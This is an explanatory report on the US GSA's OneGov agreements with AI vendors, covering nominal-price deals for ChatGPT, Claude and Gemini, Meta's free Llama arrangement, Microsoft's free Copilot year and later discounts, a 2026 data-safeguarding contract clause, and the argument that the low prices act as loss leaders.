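# GSA OneGov AI agreements with Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and other vendors

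## What OneGov is and how an agency buys AI through it

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. In 2025 it reached arrangements with several artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Meta let agencies use its Llama models for free. Users can download these models and run them on their own systems under Meta's licence. Microsoft offered a free year of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, to agencies on its more expensive government licence. Perplexity offered its research tool, which answers questions and cites its sources, for 25 cents per agency.

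These arrangements belong to OneGov, a programme GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate with technology makers as if the whole government were a single buyer. AI is only part of the programme. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* reports 19 agreements in the first nine months, including deals with Adobe, Docusign and Oracle. GSA's public list for the programme, *OneGov IT*, showed 23 open discounts in 2026. The list includes Microsoft and Perplexity but not Meta's Llama, presumably because an agency has nothing to order from Meta. However, MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, counts Meta among the OneGov vendors.

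### Why agencies paid different prices

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, according to GSA, but agencies have seldom bought it together. They signed their own contracts, mostly with resellers, which are firms such as Carahsoft that hold a government contract and sell other companies' products through it. Agencies that wanted the same licence negotiated separately, often with different sellers. GSA blames this for the wide price differences it found between agencies buying identical software.

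GSA has described the Microsoft case most fully. Starting in 2023, a GSA office collected the Microsoft contracts of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. It found more than 150 terms that varied enough to be worth standardising. It also found "substantial variance in pricing from resellers", which the size of the purchase did not always explain. These are GSA's own findings, and it does not say how large the price differences were.

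When GSA (2025) launched OneGov, it promised to deal directly with original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), the companies that make products, including software. GSA and the manufacturer agree on a baseline price that applies regardless of which agency orders or which seller takes the order. An agency with unusual needs can still negotiate from that baseline. Resellers still handle integration, logistics and compliance.

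In practice, resellers have kept a larger role than that. GSA concedes that many of the early limited-time offers ran through resellers, and calls this a transition towards contracts held by the makers. So although GSA negotiated the AI deals directly with the makers, the sales often went through resellers.

### From offer to order

A OneGov purchase begins when the maker sends GSA a list of products and a proposed discount. GSA wants the products to be in broad use already, and the offer to be open to every agency and at least as good as any discount then available. It also wants offers to last until 30 September 2027 or longer, but none of the first three AI offers, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ran that long. Those deals also don't fit easily into GSA's order of priority. Its first tier consists of software and cloud companies with more than $500 million in annual federal sales and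 customers in all 24 of the large agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic are very unlikely to have met that test in August 2025, so the AI deals seem to have followed a separate process.

Once GSA and the maker agree, the offer goes onto the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Axios (2025) reported that GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 5 August 2025. A reseller usually holds the Schedule contract. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, the sales page for the Claude promotion, states that the $1 price was available only on Carahsoft's Schedule contract.

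The agency then has to justify its choice. Subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common rulebook for purchasing, governs orders from the Schedule, and GSA tells agencies that OneGov offers are not exempt from it. A contracting officer must still obtain quotes, document that sellers had a fair opportunity, and follow any approval thresholds the agency sets. Under a rewrite of the FAR, subpart 8.4 now refers buyers to detailed procedures that GSA has moved to subpart 538.71 of its own acquisition rules. GSA's change took effect on 3 November 2025, according to the National Law Review.

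The value of a quote is less clear when only one reseller offers the promotional price, as with Claude for a dollar. An agency could meaningfully compare Claude only with rival products, and would have done so on quality and security because they all cost close to nothing.

Security approval comes next. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses and authorises the cloud services that agencies use, and GSA tells buyers that a cloud provider must hold a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one. Before employees can use the product, the agency's own officials must also grant an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the risk of running the product with the agency's data. GSA advises agencies to build on an authority that another agency has already granted, to avoid repeating the work.

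According to Anthropic's guidance for public-sector customers, FedRAMP applies to a cloud service, not to the AI model inside it. The same model can therefore reach an agency through both authorised and unauthorised services. The $1 Claude promotion included both kinds. Claude for Government is authorised at FedRAMP's High level, which allows it to process sensitive unclassified material such as law enforcement records. Claude Enterprise has no FedRAMP authorisation. Anthropic instead cites an outside assessor's attestation that it meets the standard for controlled unclassified information, so an agency's security office had different evidence to consider for each product.

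With that approval, an executive agency places its order through the Schedule. For the Claude offer, courts and congressional offices had to use their own contract channels. An agency can also authorise one of its contractors, in writing, to order at OneGov prices for government work. A GSA official said, in remarks reported by FedScoop, that agencies had placed more than 120 orders against the AI offers by May 2026.

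Each of those orders was a separate decision, because a OneGov agreement sets a price and terms but doesn't require any agency to buy. Washington Technology's *Microsoft offers major discounts to government customers in latest ‘OneGov’ deal* quotes GSA as saying that agencies "can opt in to any or all of these offers". An executive order of March 2025 directs agencies to use central contracts for common purchases, and GSA says it will encourage compliance through reporting and regular contact with agencies' technology and procurement chiefs. This puts some pressure on agencies to buy through central contracts, but they still choose which products to buy, if any.

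### Trying models first: USAi

Agencies can also test models before ordering any. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, its own platform where federal staff can use and compare several companies' models, and offered it to agencies free for a six-month trial. GSA signed a memorandum of understanding with each partner agency and set up a dedicated environment for it. In March 2026 GSA began a joint project with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop clearer and more consistent ways of testing AI systems before agencies use them.

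USAi is no longer free. GSA's page for AI buyers listed it at no cost on 27 February 2026, but the 25 November version, *Buy SI*, lists a platform fee plus the cost of whatever the agency uses. An agency that wants to compare models on a neutral platform now has to budget for it. The "SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) traces the term to a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) is about a Maryland software firm that has a similar name but no connection with GSA's USAi.

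### The policy behind the offers

GSA ties nearly every AI agreement to the same three White House documents. America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) calls for wider use of AI across government and better methods of evaluating it. The other two are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and its title pairs faster adoption with "Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust". M-25-22 covers how they buy it, with the stated aim of making purchasing efficient. Together, these documents push agencies to adopt AI quickly while keeping it under governance, and low prices serve the first aim far more directly than the second.

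GSA advises agencies to start from a defined problem rather than a vendor's product, and to try the tool on a small group of staff before buying at scale. An agency should establish what data the tool may receive and where that data goes. It should involve the chief AI officer, the privacy officer and the heads of information technology, data and security in the decision. GSA also warns that usage costs can grow quickly and recommends setting limits and reviewing consumption reports, though this advice mattered little while the leading products cost a dollar.

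### The prices of August 2025

OpenAI's agreement came first. Under the terms GSA announced, each participating agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, with unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days and staff training. Anthropic followed on 12 August with a deal that GSA (2025) described as up to a year of Claude for $1, open to all three branches of government, with technical help using it. On 21 August GSA (2025) announced Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, which included Google's NotebookLM research tool, video and image generation, and ready-made AI agents.

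Published accounts disagree on the unit of Anthropic's price. GSA's August 2025 announcement gives it as "$1 Per Agency", and Carahsoft, which took the orders, sold the product "priced per organization". GSA's 2026 list gives $1 per user. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) repeats that figure, while Anthropic's own guidance lists "$1/month" and limits the offer to Claude for Government. Per-agency pricing is the best supported for the original deal, because GSA's announcement and Carahsoft's terms agree. The end date also changed, from 10 August 2026 on Carahsoft's page to 30 September on GSA's list and then to 31 October, so GSA may have been listing a revised offer in 2026, or it may have mislabelled the old one.

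The difference involved little money. An agency with 1,000 users would have owed $1 if the price was per agency and $1,000 if it was per user, compared with $720,000 a year at the $60 per seat per month that Anthropic lists for Claude for Government. Carahsoft's limits on which models were included mattered more in practice, because its terms restricted the promotion to Haiku and Sonnet and left out Opus, Anthropic's larger line.

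By late November 2026 two of the three nominal prices had gone.

| Product | Offer of August 2025 | Price listed on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for one year | 50% off token charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per agency for up to one year | 40% off token charges until January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency, through 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

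Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token-based bill rises with use. When GSA announced OpenAI's new terms, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said the first offers had let agencies try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. She called paying for consumption "the next logical step". The OpenAI agreement has no access fee and no minimum order. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) also promises no minimum spend, and extends the discount to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

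The change is still large for a federal agency. Under the first offers, heavy use cost no more than light use, so an agency had no financial reason to track how much it used. A 50% discount halves the bill only if use stays level. An agency that triples its use will pay 50% more than its original use would have cost at full price. Agencies on Gemini have not yet had to make that calculation, because Google's 47-cent price runs until February 2027.

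## Meta's Llama models: approval without a purchase

The arrangement with Meta has no promotional price that could expire. When GSA announced it on 22 September 2025, anyone could already download Llama for free. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* explained that this left nothing to negotiate. GSA called the arrangement "unique" for the same reason, and said it had instead worked on verifying that Llama "meets federal requirements" and on giving agencies consistent access.

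According to Washington Technology's *Meta offers agencies access to its open source AI models*, agencies gained an assurance about models that were already public. The value of that assurance depends on what GSA checked.

### What GSA checked

GSA did not say in its announcement which requirements it meant, which versions of Llama it had examined or how. It cited no test results or report. Meta's statement repeats GSA's wording and adds no detail. An agency's security office could not rely on these announcements alone, because they contain no evidence it could keep on file.

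The check cannot have been a FedRAMP authorisation, because a model on its own cannot receive one. GSA also wrote of giving agencies access in line with the government's "legal requirements", which suggests that its staff reviewed the legal terms. Such a review could save each agency's lawyers from starting afresh, but it would not measure how often Llama gives wrong answers or how easily a user can get it to ignore its instructions.

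Earlier in 2025, Amazon received federal authorisations to run Meta's models in high-sensitivity government computing environments, according to FedScoop's *Meta offers Llama AI models to government for free in GSA deal*. Agencies could therefore use Llama in a secure cloud before GSA's announcement.

### What an agency still has to do

A Llama download is a set of files containing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. It is not a finished product like ChatGPT Enterprise, so someone has to supply the computers, the chat window, the login system and any connection to the agency's documents.

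The agency first chooses a version, which largely determines the hardware it needs. Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the smallest needs about 16 gigabytes of memory just to hold the model, which fits on a single specialised processor. The largest needs about 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. Engineers can compress a model to fit smaller machines, but this usually reduces its quality somewhat.

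Meta's licence is free but has conditions. Anyone who redistributes Llama must pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama", and Meta can end the licence if a user breaks its terms. Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy, which has prohibited military uses, although Meta separately made Llama available to US national-security agencies and their contractors.

The agency then needs somewhere to run the model. It can use its own servers, which means buying the hardware and employing people to maintain it. It can rent servers from an authorised cloud provider and install Llama there, usually paying by the hour even when no one is using the model. Or it can use a cloud company's service that runs Llama and charges by the token. GSA reminds buyers that they may already have access to AI through existing government cloud platforms, so some agencies can skip part of this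 work.

Wherever the model runs, the agency's officials still have to test Llama on the agency's own tasks and grant an authority to operate. They should not expect another part of government to have done this for them. White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks for the time being, according to a New York Times report cited in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

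After launch, staff still have to patch the software around the model, watch for misuse, and decide when to move to a newer version and test again. GSA and Meta announced no training or technical help for Llama, so an agency without its own engineers would probably have to hire a contractor.

### Free to download, not free to run

Meta's statement is inconsistent about the cost. Its summary says agencies can build, deploy and scale applications "for free", while the main text says "at a lower cost". GSA used only the second phrase, which is the accurate one if the comparison is with a commercial product at its normal price.

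In September 2025, however, agencies were paying only nominal fees for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and those fees included the computing. For ordinary office work, Llama was almost certainly more expensive, since renting a suitable server for a month costs far more than a dollar.

The cost comparison has moved in Llama's favour since OpenAI and Anthropic switched to charging by the token. An agency running Llama on its own machines pays a largely fixed amount, so the cost per answer falls as its staff use the model more. Heavy, steady use can justify the hardware, but occasional use seldom will, because the machines cost nearly as much when they are idle.

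Other OneGov offers may reduce the cost of hosting Llama. GSA's August 2026 list included up to $1 billion in Amazon cloud credits, shared across agencies and available until the end of 2028. It also included 20% off Microsoft's Azure cloud and, until 30 September 2026, 20% off Google's own cloud services. The Amazon credits are for moving systems to the cloud, modernising them and training staff. GSA does not mention Llama in any of these offers, so an agency would have to ask whether running it qualifies.

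### Control of data and dependence on vendors

GSA argued mainly that Llama lets agencies keep "full control over data processing and storage" and rely less on closed providers, which offer a model only as a service and do not release its parameters.

The argument about data is strongest when an agency runs Llama on its own servers, because Meta then receives none of the agency's questions or documents, and the agency decides what to keep and for how long. In a commercial cloud, the data still does not reach Meta, but it passes through the cloud company's systems, so the agency depends on that company's contract and security. An agency that runs its own servers is also liable if a badly configured one leaks records, and it cannot blame a model vendor.

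Llama makes an agency less dependent on its vendor than the dollar deals do. FedScoop noted in 2025 that nobody had said how long Meta would keep offering Llama for free. That matters less than it would for ChatGPT, because a copy already running on an agency's machines keeps working after a promotion ends. Meta could still charge for its better models, leaving the agency with an ageing one. An agency can also become dependent on whoever hosts Llama or built the application around it, but it could move the same model to another host, whereas the maker of a closed model decides where it runs.

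Both arguments therefore hold best for agencies with strong technical teams. Other agencies that use Llama depend on a cloud provider or contractor instead of a model company.

### Signs of use

Meta's statement gives two earlier examples of Llama in government work: the national-security access, and a project that sent Llama to the International Space Station's National Laboratory. Both came before the OneGov arrangement, so neither shows whether the arrangement led civilian agencies to adopt Llama. GSA had counted more than 120 orders against its AI offers by May 2026, but that total doesn't measure Llama adoption either, because an agency can download Llama without placing an order.

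GSA's purchasing pages are just as uninformative. Meta is missing from both the August list of discounts and the AI table of 25 November 2026. This does not mean that GSA withdrew its approval, since both pages list only things to buy. GSA's announcement names Llama and does not cover later families such as Meta's Muse models. GSA's reasoning that a free model needs no negotiation would apply to those models only if Meta also gave them away.

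### How a data clause threatened open models

Llama can also reach an agency as a component of something a contractor sells. In 2026 GSA came close to making that much harder through a standard contract clause it was drafting to protect government data in large language models (LLMs), the type of AI that includes Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first draft to January and a second to March, and says a revised version opened for formal comment on 17 June.

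The March draft banned foreign AI outright, including open-source components (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA softened the ban in June. Since Meta is an American company, the greater difficulty for Llama was flowdown, which requires a contractor to pass some of its own duties on to its suppliers.

Suppose a contractor sells an agency a document-search tool built on Llama. The June draft required contractors to flow the government's terms down to companies in certain roles, including the model's developer, so the contractor would have had to bind Meta to those terms. But Meta may have no agreement with the contractor beyond its public licence, never sees the agency's documents, and has little reason to sign. If Meta refused, the contractor could comply only by switching to a model whose maker would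 accept the terms, most likely a closed one.

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, argued that the flowdown rules would exclude open publishers from government contracts. It pointed to a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, defended open-weight models. The signatories argued that closed models are also "not inherently safe" because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers of open models who do not host them. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flowdown duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

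Palantir, which sells a data platform that runs other companies' models, objected from the platform's side. It said holding a platform responsible for a model it does not control was "irrational", and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because if neither the publisher nor the platform answers for a model's behaviour, the agency has to. Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That works well for leaks and misuse of data, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the model gives bad answers.

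### The clause GSA issued

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. On 28 September 2026 it issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through a contract update due on 6 November. GSA has yet to complete formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can meanwhile add the clause to existing contracts too.

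Flowdown now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. This seems to exclude a company that publishes a model but never handles an agency's data, so the contractor with the Llama-based search tool should no longer need Meta's signature. A cloud company that runs Llama for the contractor and processes the agency's documents would still have to accept the terms.

The clause also defines different kinds of openness, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A "fully open model" has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets open to public inspection, while an "open-weight model" has public parameters but keeps its training code and data private. Llama is an open-weight model under these definitions, although GSA called it "open source" in 2025.

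Contractors need not pass the clause's terms on foreign ownership and control down to suppliers of fully open models, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models. The lack of an exemption matters more for foreign open-weight models than for Llama, though it could still add paperwork if a foreign-owned firm handles government data while hosting or adapting Llama for a contractor.

Part of Palantir's complaint still applies. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers. But a contractor that downloaded Llama did not train it and can only adjust it afterwards. The main contractor must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less truthful. The government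 can suspend use of the model at any time.

The dispute over political content has narrowed but continues. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft included those principles in the contract. GSA removed most of that language but kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though with less leeway than before.

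None of these terms protects an agency that downloads Llama and runs it on its own servers. The clause applies when the government buys an AI system, and a free download involves no contractor. The agency uses Llama under Meta's public licence, and no one outside the agency has a contractual duty to report a fault in the model.

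## Microsoft's free year of Copilot and the prices that follow

Millions of federal employees already used Microsoft's software when GSA announced the company's OneGov agreement on 2 September 2025. Agencies could switch on Copilot within those programs, whereas using Llama required them to build a product around the model. Agencies with Microsoft's G5 licence would pay nothing for Copilot for up to a year.

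The agreement also covered much of what Microsoft sells to government. The table combines the terms GSA announced with the percentages it later listed.

| Product | Offer |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free for up to 12 months for G5 customers |
| Microsoft 365 G5 | 25% off |
| Upgrade from G3 to G5 | 70% off the difference |
| Azure cloud services | 20% off, with no fees for moving data out |
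| Sentinel and Azure Monitor, for security monitoring | 50% off |
| Entra ID Governance, which manages staff access to systems | 75% off |
| Dynamics 365, for case management, supply chains and similar work | Free for up to a year for eligible uses |

Microsoft also promised $20 million in support services to help agencies adopt the products, along with free workshops on cutting duplicate software. It said it would not charge a fee for each AI agent an agency built. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* limits the offers to customers with an Enterprise Agreement, its contract for large organisations, and excludes two other licensing programmes, so some small agencies were probably left out.

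Copilot's security approval also limited the offer at first. Microsoft 365 and Azure had FedRAMP authorisation at the High level, but Copilot had only reached Moderate, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft to offer Copilot for free to some government customers*. Microsoft hoped to get Copilot approved at the High level later in 2025, so an agency with more sensitive data could have lost part of its free year waiting if it opted in immediately.

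### Why the G5 condition matters

GSA describes G5 as a plan for agencies that need advanced security. It adds threat protection, data-analysis software and telephone features to G3. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in an investigation that G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than G3's.

Suppose G3 costs $100 per user and G5 costs $160. With the discounts, an agency already on G5 pays $120. An agency that upgrades from G3 pays its usual $100 plus 30% of the $60 difference, or $118, which is 18% more than before. Both get Copilot free. Once the discounts end, both pay $160, not counting Copilot. The first agency is then back to its old price, while the second pays 60% more than it did on G3.

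The upgrade can still be worthwhile if the agency needs the security features or can cancel other products that do the same job. An agency that mainly wants an AI assistant is paying for a lot more than that. An agency that upgraded would also have needed to check that it qualified for free Copilot, because Microsoft's announcement offered it to "existing" G5 users, while GSA's referred only to G5 customers.

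### From free to full price

GSA promised only "substantial discounts in subsequent years", and FedScoop noted at the launch that Microsoft's prices after the first year were unclear. Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*, a reseller's sales page, lists Copilot at 50% off in the second year and 25% off in the third, and G5 at 25% off in both. Only agencies that opted in by 30 September 2026 qualify.

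For an agency with 10,000 users, at an assumed list price of $30 per user per month, Copilot would cost:

| Year | Discount on Copilot | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | $0 |
| Second | 50% | $1.8 million |
| Third | 25% | $2.7 million |
| Fourth | None | $3.6 million |

Over the first three years, the agency pays $4.5 million instead of $10.8 million, a discount of about 58%. But from the second year, its bill grows by $900,000 a year even with no added users. In the fourth year it also loses the discount on G5, so both prices rise at the same time.

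Carahsoft counts the years from each agency's enrolment date. An agency that joined in September 2025 is already paying for Copilot, while one that joined on the last day may have it free until September 2027. An agency with 10,000 users can reduce its bill by renewing fewer licences. If only 4,000 of them use Copilot regularly, renewing just those licences would cost $720,000 in the second year. Carahsoft advises agencies to track active use and time saved, start planning early for the third year, and promote wider use. Carahsoft sells the licences, so it has a commercial interest in wider use.

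Neither GSA nor Microsoft has publicly confirmed Carahsoft's percentages, but their statements are consistent with the schedule. GSA lists a "multi-year blended discount" on G5 and Copilot, and Microsoft promised reduced prices for up to 36 months. An agency should still rely on the prices in its own order. GSA and Microsoft do not appear to have announced a second opt-in period, so an agency that missed the deadline would have to negotiate for itself.

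Microsoft has also introduced a more expensive plan, G7. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* that it would go on sale to Microsoft's government cloud customers the day after the opt-in closed. The commercial version costs $99 per user per month. Carahsoft's schedule mentions only G5, so an agency considering G7 would have to ask whether it could keep its discounts.

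### Projected and reported savings

GSA estimated that the Microsoft agreement could save $3.1 billion in its first year. Microsoft gave a similar figure and put the total value at more than $6 billion over three years. If both estimates use the same method, the second and third years together are worth about as much as the first.

GSA later reported much smaller savings, even though its figures covered every OneGov vendor. In April 2026, GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* reported a total of $1.1 billion for 20 agreements. By September GSA had raised the figure to about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements.

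These figures cover different periods. The $3.1 billion was a forecast for Microsoft alone over the year from September 2025. The $1.1 billion covers April 2025 to April 2026, so it includes only seven months of the Microsoft agreement. The September total covers about 17 months, including the agreement's full first year. Even if all of it had come from Microsoft, it would equal 54% of the forecast.

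The figures also measure different things. GSA called the $3.1 billion "potential" savings, which depended on how many agencies accepted the offers, while the later totals are savings GSA says OneGov achieved. GSA's Birgit Smeltzer pointed out in Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* that those totals could be too low, because some agencies may have used OneGov prices to negotiate contracts that GSA doesn't see. The comparison is also slightly early if the forecast meant each agency's own first year, since some agencies joined late.

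A stronger reason to think the totals are too high is that GSA may be comparing the discounted prices with list prices. It has not said which prices it uses, but if it uses list prices, it is counting savings on products that agencies would never have bought at full price. The $1.4 billion for AI is $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, and few agencies can have been spending that much per employee on AI assistants before. The remaining $280 million or so covers all the discounts outside AI. GSA doesn't say whether it counts free Copilot as an AI saving.

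*GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings*, a 2025 opinion piece in Washington Technology, doubted the forecast. It compared the number to the ceiling on a large federal contract, which actual orders rarely reach. It also questioned whether Microsoft would give up billions in revenue, and suggested that the company had found a way to turn the discounts into growth. Carahsoft's page now values the Microsoft offers at "over $1B", but doesn't say over what period.

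### The case that these prices are loss leaders

A loss leader is a product that a shop sells below cost to bring in customers who will spend more later. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the OneGov AI prices work the same way. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes her describing the low price as "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk".

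She argues that a price near zero removes the usual reason to hesitate, so an agency adopts the tool before it knows the long-term cost. Its employees then build the tool into their routines and store projects in it. When the promotion ends, the agency has to weigh the new price against the disruption of retraining staff and rebuilding their work elsewhere. The vendor knows this, so in her view the agency bargains from a weaker position than it had at the start.

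Tillipman calls the problem behavioural lock-in, by which she means that most people stay with what they have because moving is a nuisance, not that agencies are technically unable to leave. She therefore recommends that agencies settle the later prices and their exit rights before adopting a product, and that GSA publish those terms for every OneGov offer.

She also connects the offers to an older rule on "buying-in", section 3.501 of the FAR. Buying-in means offering a price below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. A company might recover it by raising the price after it wins, or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. Companies may still make low offers under the rule, but contracting officers are supposed to keep them from recovering such losses through later pricing, and to seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical.

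The first instruction matters little here because it applies to follow-on contracts whose costs the government analyses, and agencies usually judge commercial software by comparing market prices. The second is more useful, and it shows how Microsoft's offer differs from the dollar deals. On Carahsoft's schedule, an agency could know Copilot's discount for three years but not its price in the fourth. By contrast, a month before the first AI deals were due to expire, FedScoop found no renewal price on Carahsoft's page for Claude. On the pages for Gemini and ChatGPT, Carahsoft said only that later prices would depend on the number of users.

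None of this proves that any company was buying in, which would require evidence that it priced below cost and expected to recover the loss from the government. A free trial can also be an honest way to show that a product works.

### Microsoft's earlier free offer

Tillipman's prediction has a precedent. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal files from federal agencies, the White House asked technology companies for help with security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica reported that the company also gave agencies G5's security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

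Former sales staff told ProPublica they had spent years trying to sell G5 to agencies that balked at the price. The consultants mattered because Microsoft had been disappointed by the take-up of an earlier free trial. Once the consultants had installed the tools and trained the staff, few agencies were likely to undo the work. A Microsoft vice-president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying for G5. Sales staff also encouraged agencies to drop rival security products as redundant. The Defense Department, which had resisted G5 because of its cost, began paying when the free period ended, as did many civilian agencies.

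Microsoft disputes the motive, saying that its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent government request, that it had no guarantee of later sales, and that agencies could use other vendors. ProPublica relied on eight former employees, most of them anonymous, although their accounts are consistent with what agencies later bought. Some agencies might have bought G5 anyway after such a serious attack.

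In 2026, ProPublica drew the comparison with OneGov's AI prices. It fits Copilot better than ChatGPT or Claude because the Copilot offer again involves G5, a free year and funded help with installation. But replacing a security system can leave an agency exposed during the change, whereas switching off a writing assistant mostly means lost time. Copilot becomes harder to replace when an agency builds its own agents on it, which Microsoft encourages by charging no fee per agent.

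The largest recent Microsoft order at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows how much money can depend on these choices. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a five-year Microsoft Enterprise Agreement worth up to $4.65 billion, which the department awarded to the reseller Dell Federal Systems in April 2025. In June 2022, a Microsoft representative had offered the department free help installing the security upgrades. That sequence is consistent with lock-in, but it doesn't show that the free offer led to the order, because the agreement covers far more than G5's security tools. OneGov's free Copilot can't have played a part either, since it came five months after the order.

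A large customer can still get a better price from a vendor it depends on by pooling its purchases. In May 2026 the Pentagon combined licences for Microsoft and other software from across the armed forces into one five-year, $9.69 billion agreement, which it expects to save $422 million a year (FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Pentagon awards Microsoft $9.7B contract to cut costs* (2026)). If that estimate holds, the Pentagon will pay about 18% less than it otherwise would have.

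Agencies can also choose a competitor. The Department of Transportation selected Google Workspace as its office suite under a five-year, $89 million contract. Google and Carahsoft told FedScoop that OneGov savings had made the contract possible. They are the sellers, but the choice shows that OneGov discounts can help Microsoft's rivals as well as Microsoft.

### How the other AI promotions ended

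The autumn 2026 renewals were the first test of Tillipman's argument on the AI offers. OpenAI began charging half price for tokens on 1 October. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the company also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, the waiver is worth $1.8 million a year, as much as Copilot would cost it in the second year of Carahsoft's schedule.

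Anthropic followed with its own token discount in late October. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites Gartner's warning that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict. It also cites Forrester's finding that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

Copilot's price per user is easier to budget for than OpenAI's token pricing, but not necessarily lower. At the assumed list price, Copilot costs $15 per user a month in the second year. An agency on OpenAI's terms would spend less than that if its average employee used less than $30 worth of tokens a month at full price. In Copilot's third year, that threshold rises to $45. The products do different jobs, but an agency with many occasional users has reason to compare their costs.

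Google has kept its 47-cent price. The offer expired on 15 November, and two days later GSA's website showed an extension to the end of February (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). This second extension also kept the 20% discount on Google's own cloud services.

Tillipman was right that much higher bills would follow the nominal prices, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear from the renewals that agencies had lost their bargaining power, because both companies still gave large discounts and required no minimum spend. An agency can therefore stop using either product without paying for unused licences. But the discount is a percentage off the list price, so if OpenAI raised its list price for tokens by a fifth, an agency with the same use and the same 50% discount would pay a fifth more.

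Google may be using the extension as a loss leader, keeping its price low to win users before charging them more. While it lasts, the extension also weakens lock-in by giving agencies a nearly free alternative as they negotiate with other vendors.

### GSA's reply

In its published answers to buyers and vendors, GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. It says agencies remain free to choose their products, and that companies compete as software makers, as installers and as bidders for each order. GSA says it judges prices using records of past spending, market research and talks with agencies and industry, aiming for prices that "reflect real market conditions".

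GSA's Smeltzer said in August 2026 that the promotional prices "will eventually increase" but that the offers had already created significant value. In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected vendors to base renewal prices on agencies' recorded use and to explain their costs. The move to token charges ties the bill to use, as he expected, but the published terms do not include the vendors' costs.

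GSA's reply is right about formal choice, because no agency has to buy or renew. But it doesn't address Tillipman's main point, the cost of changing products once staff depend on one. Competition for each order doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Dell beat one other bidder for the Veterans Affairs order, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Veterans Affairs inks 5-year $4.7B Microsoft Enterprise Agreement*, but the order was for Microsoft licences, so the bidders were presumably competing over who would sell them. An agency that wants rival makers to compete for its office software has to let them bid before it specifies Microsoft in the order.

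## Perplexity, xAI and smaller vendors, and how far the choice widened

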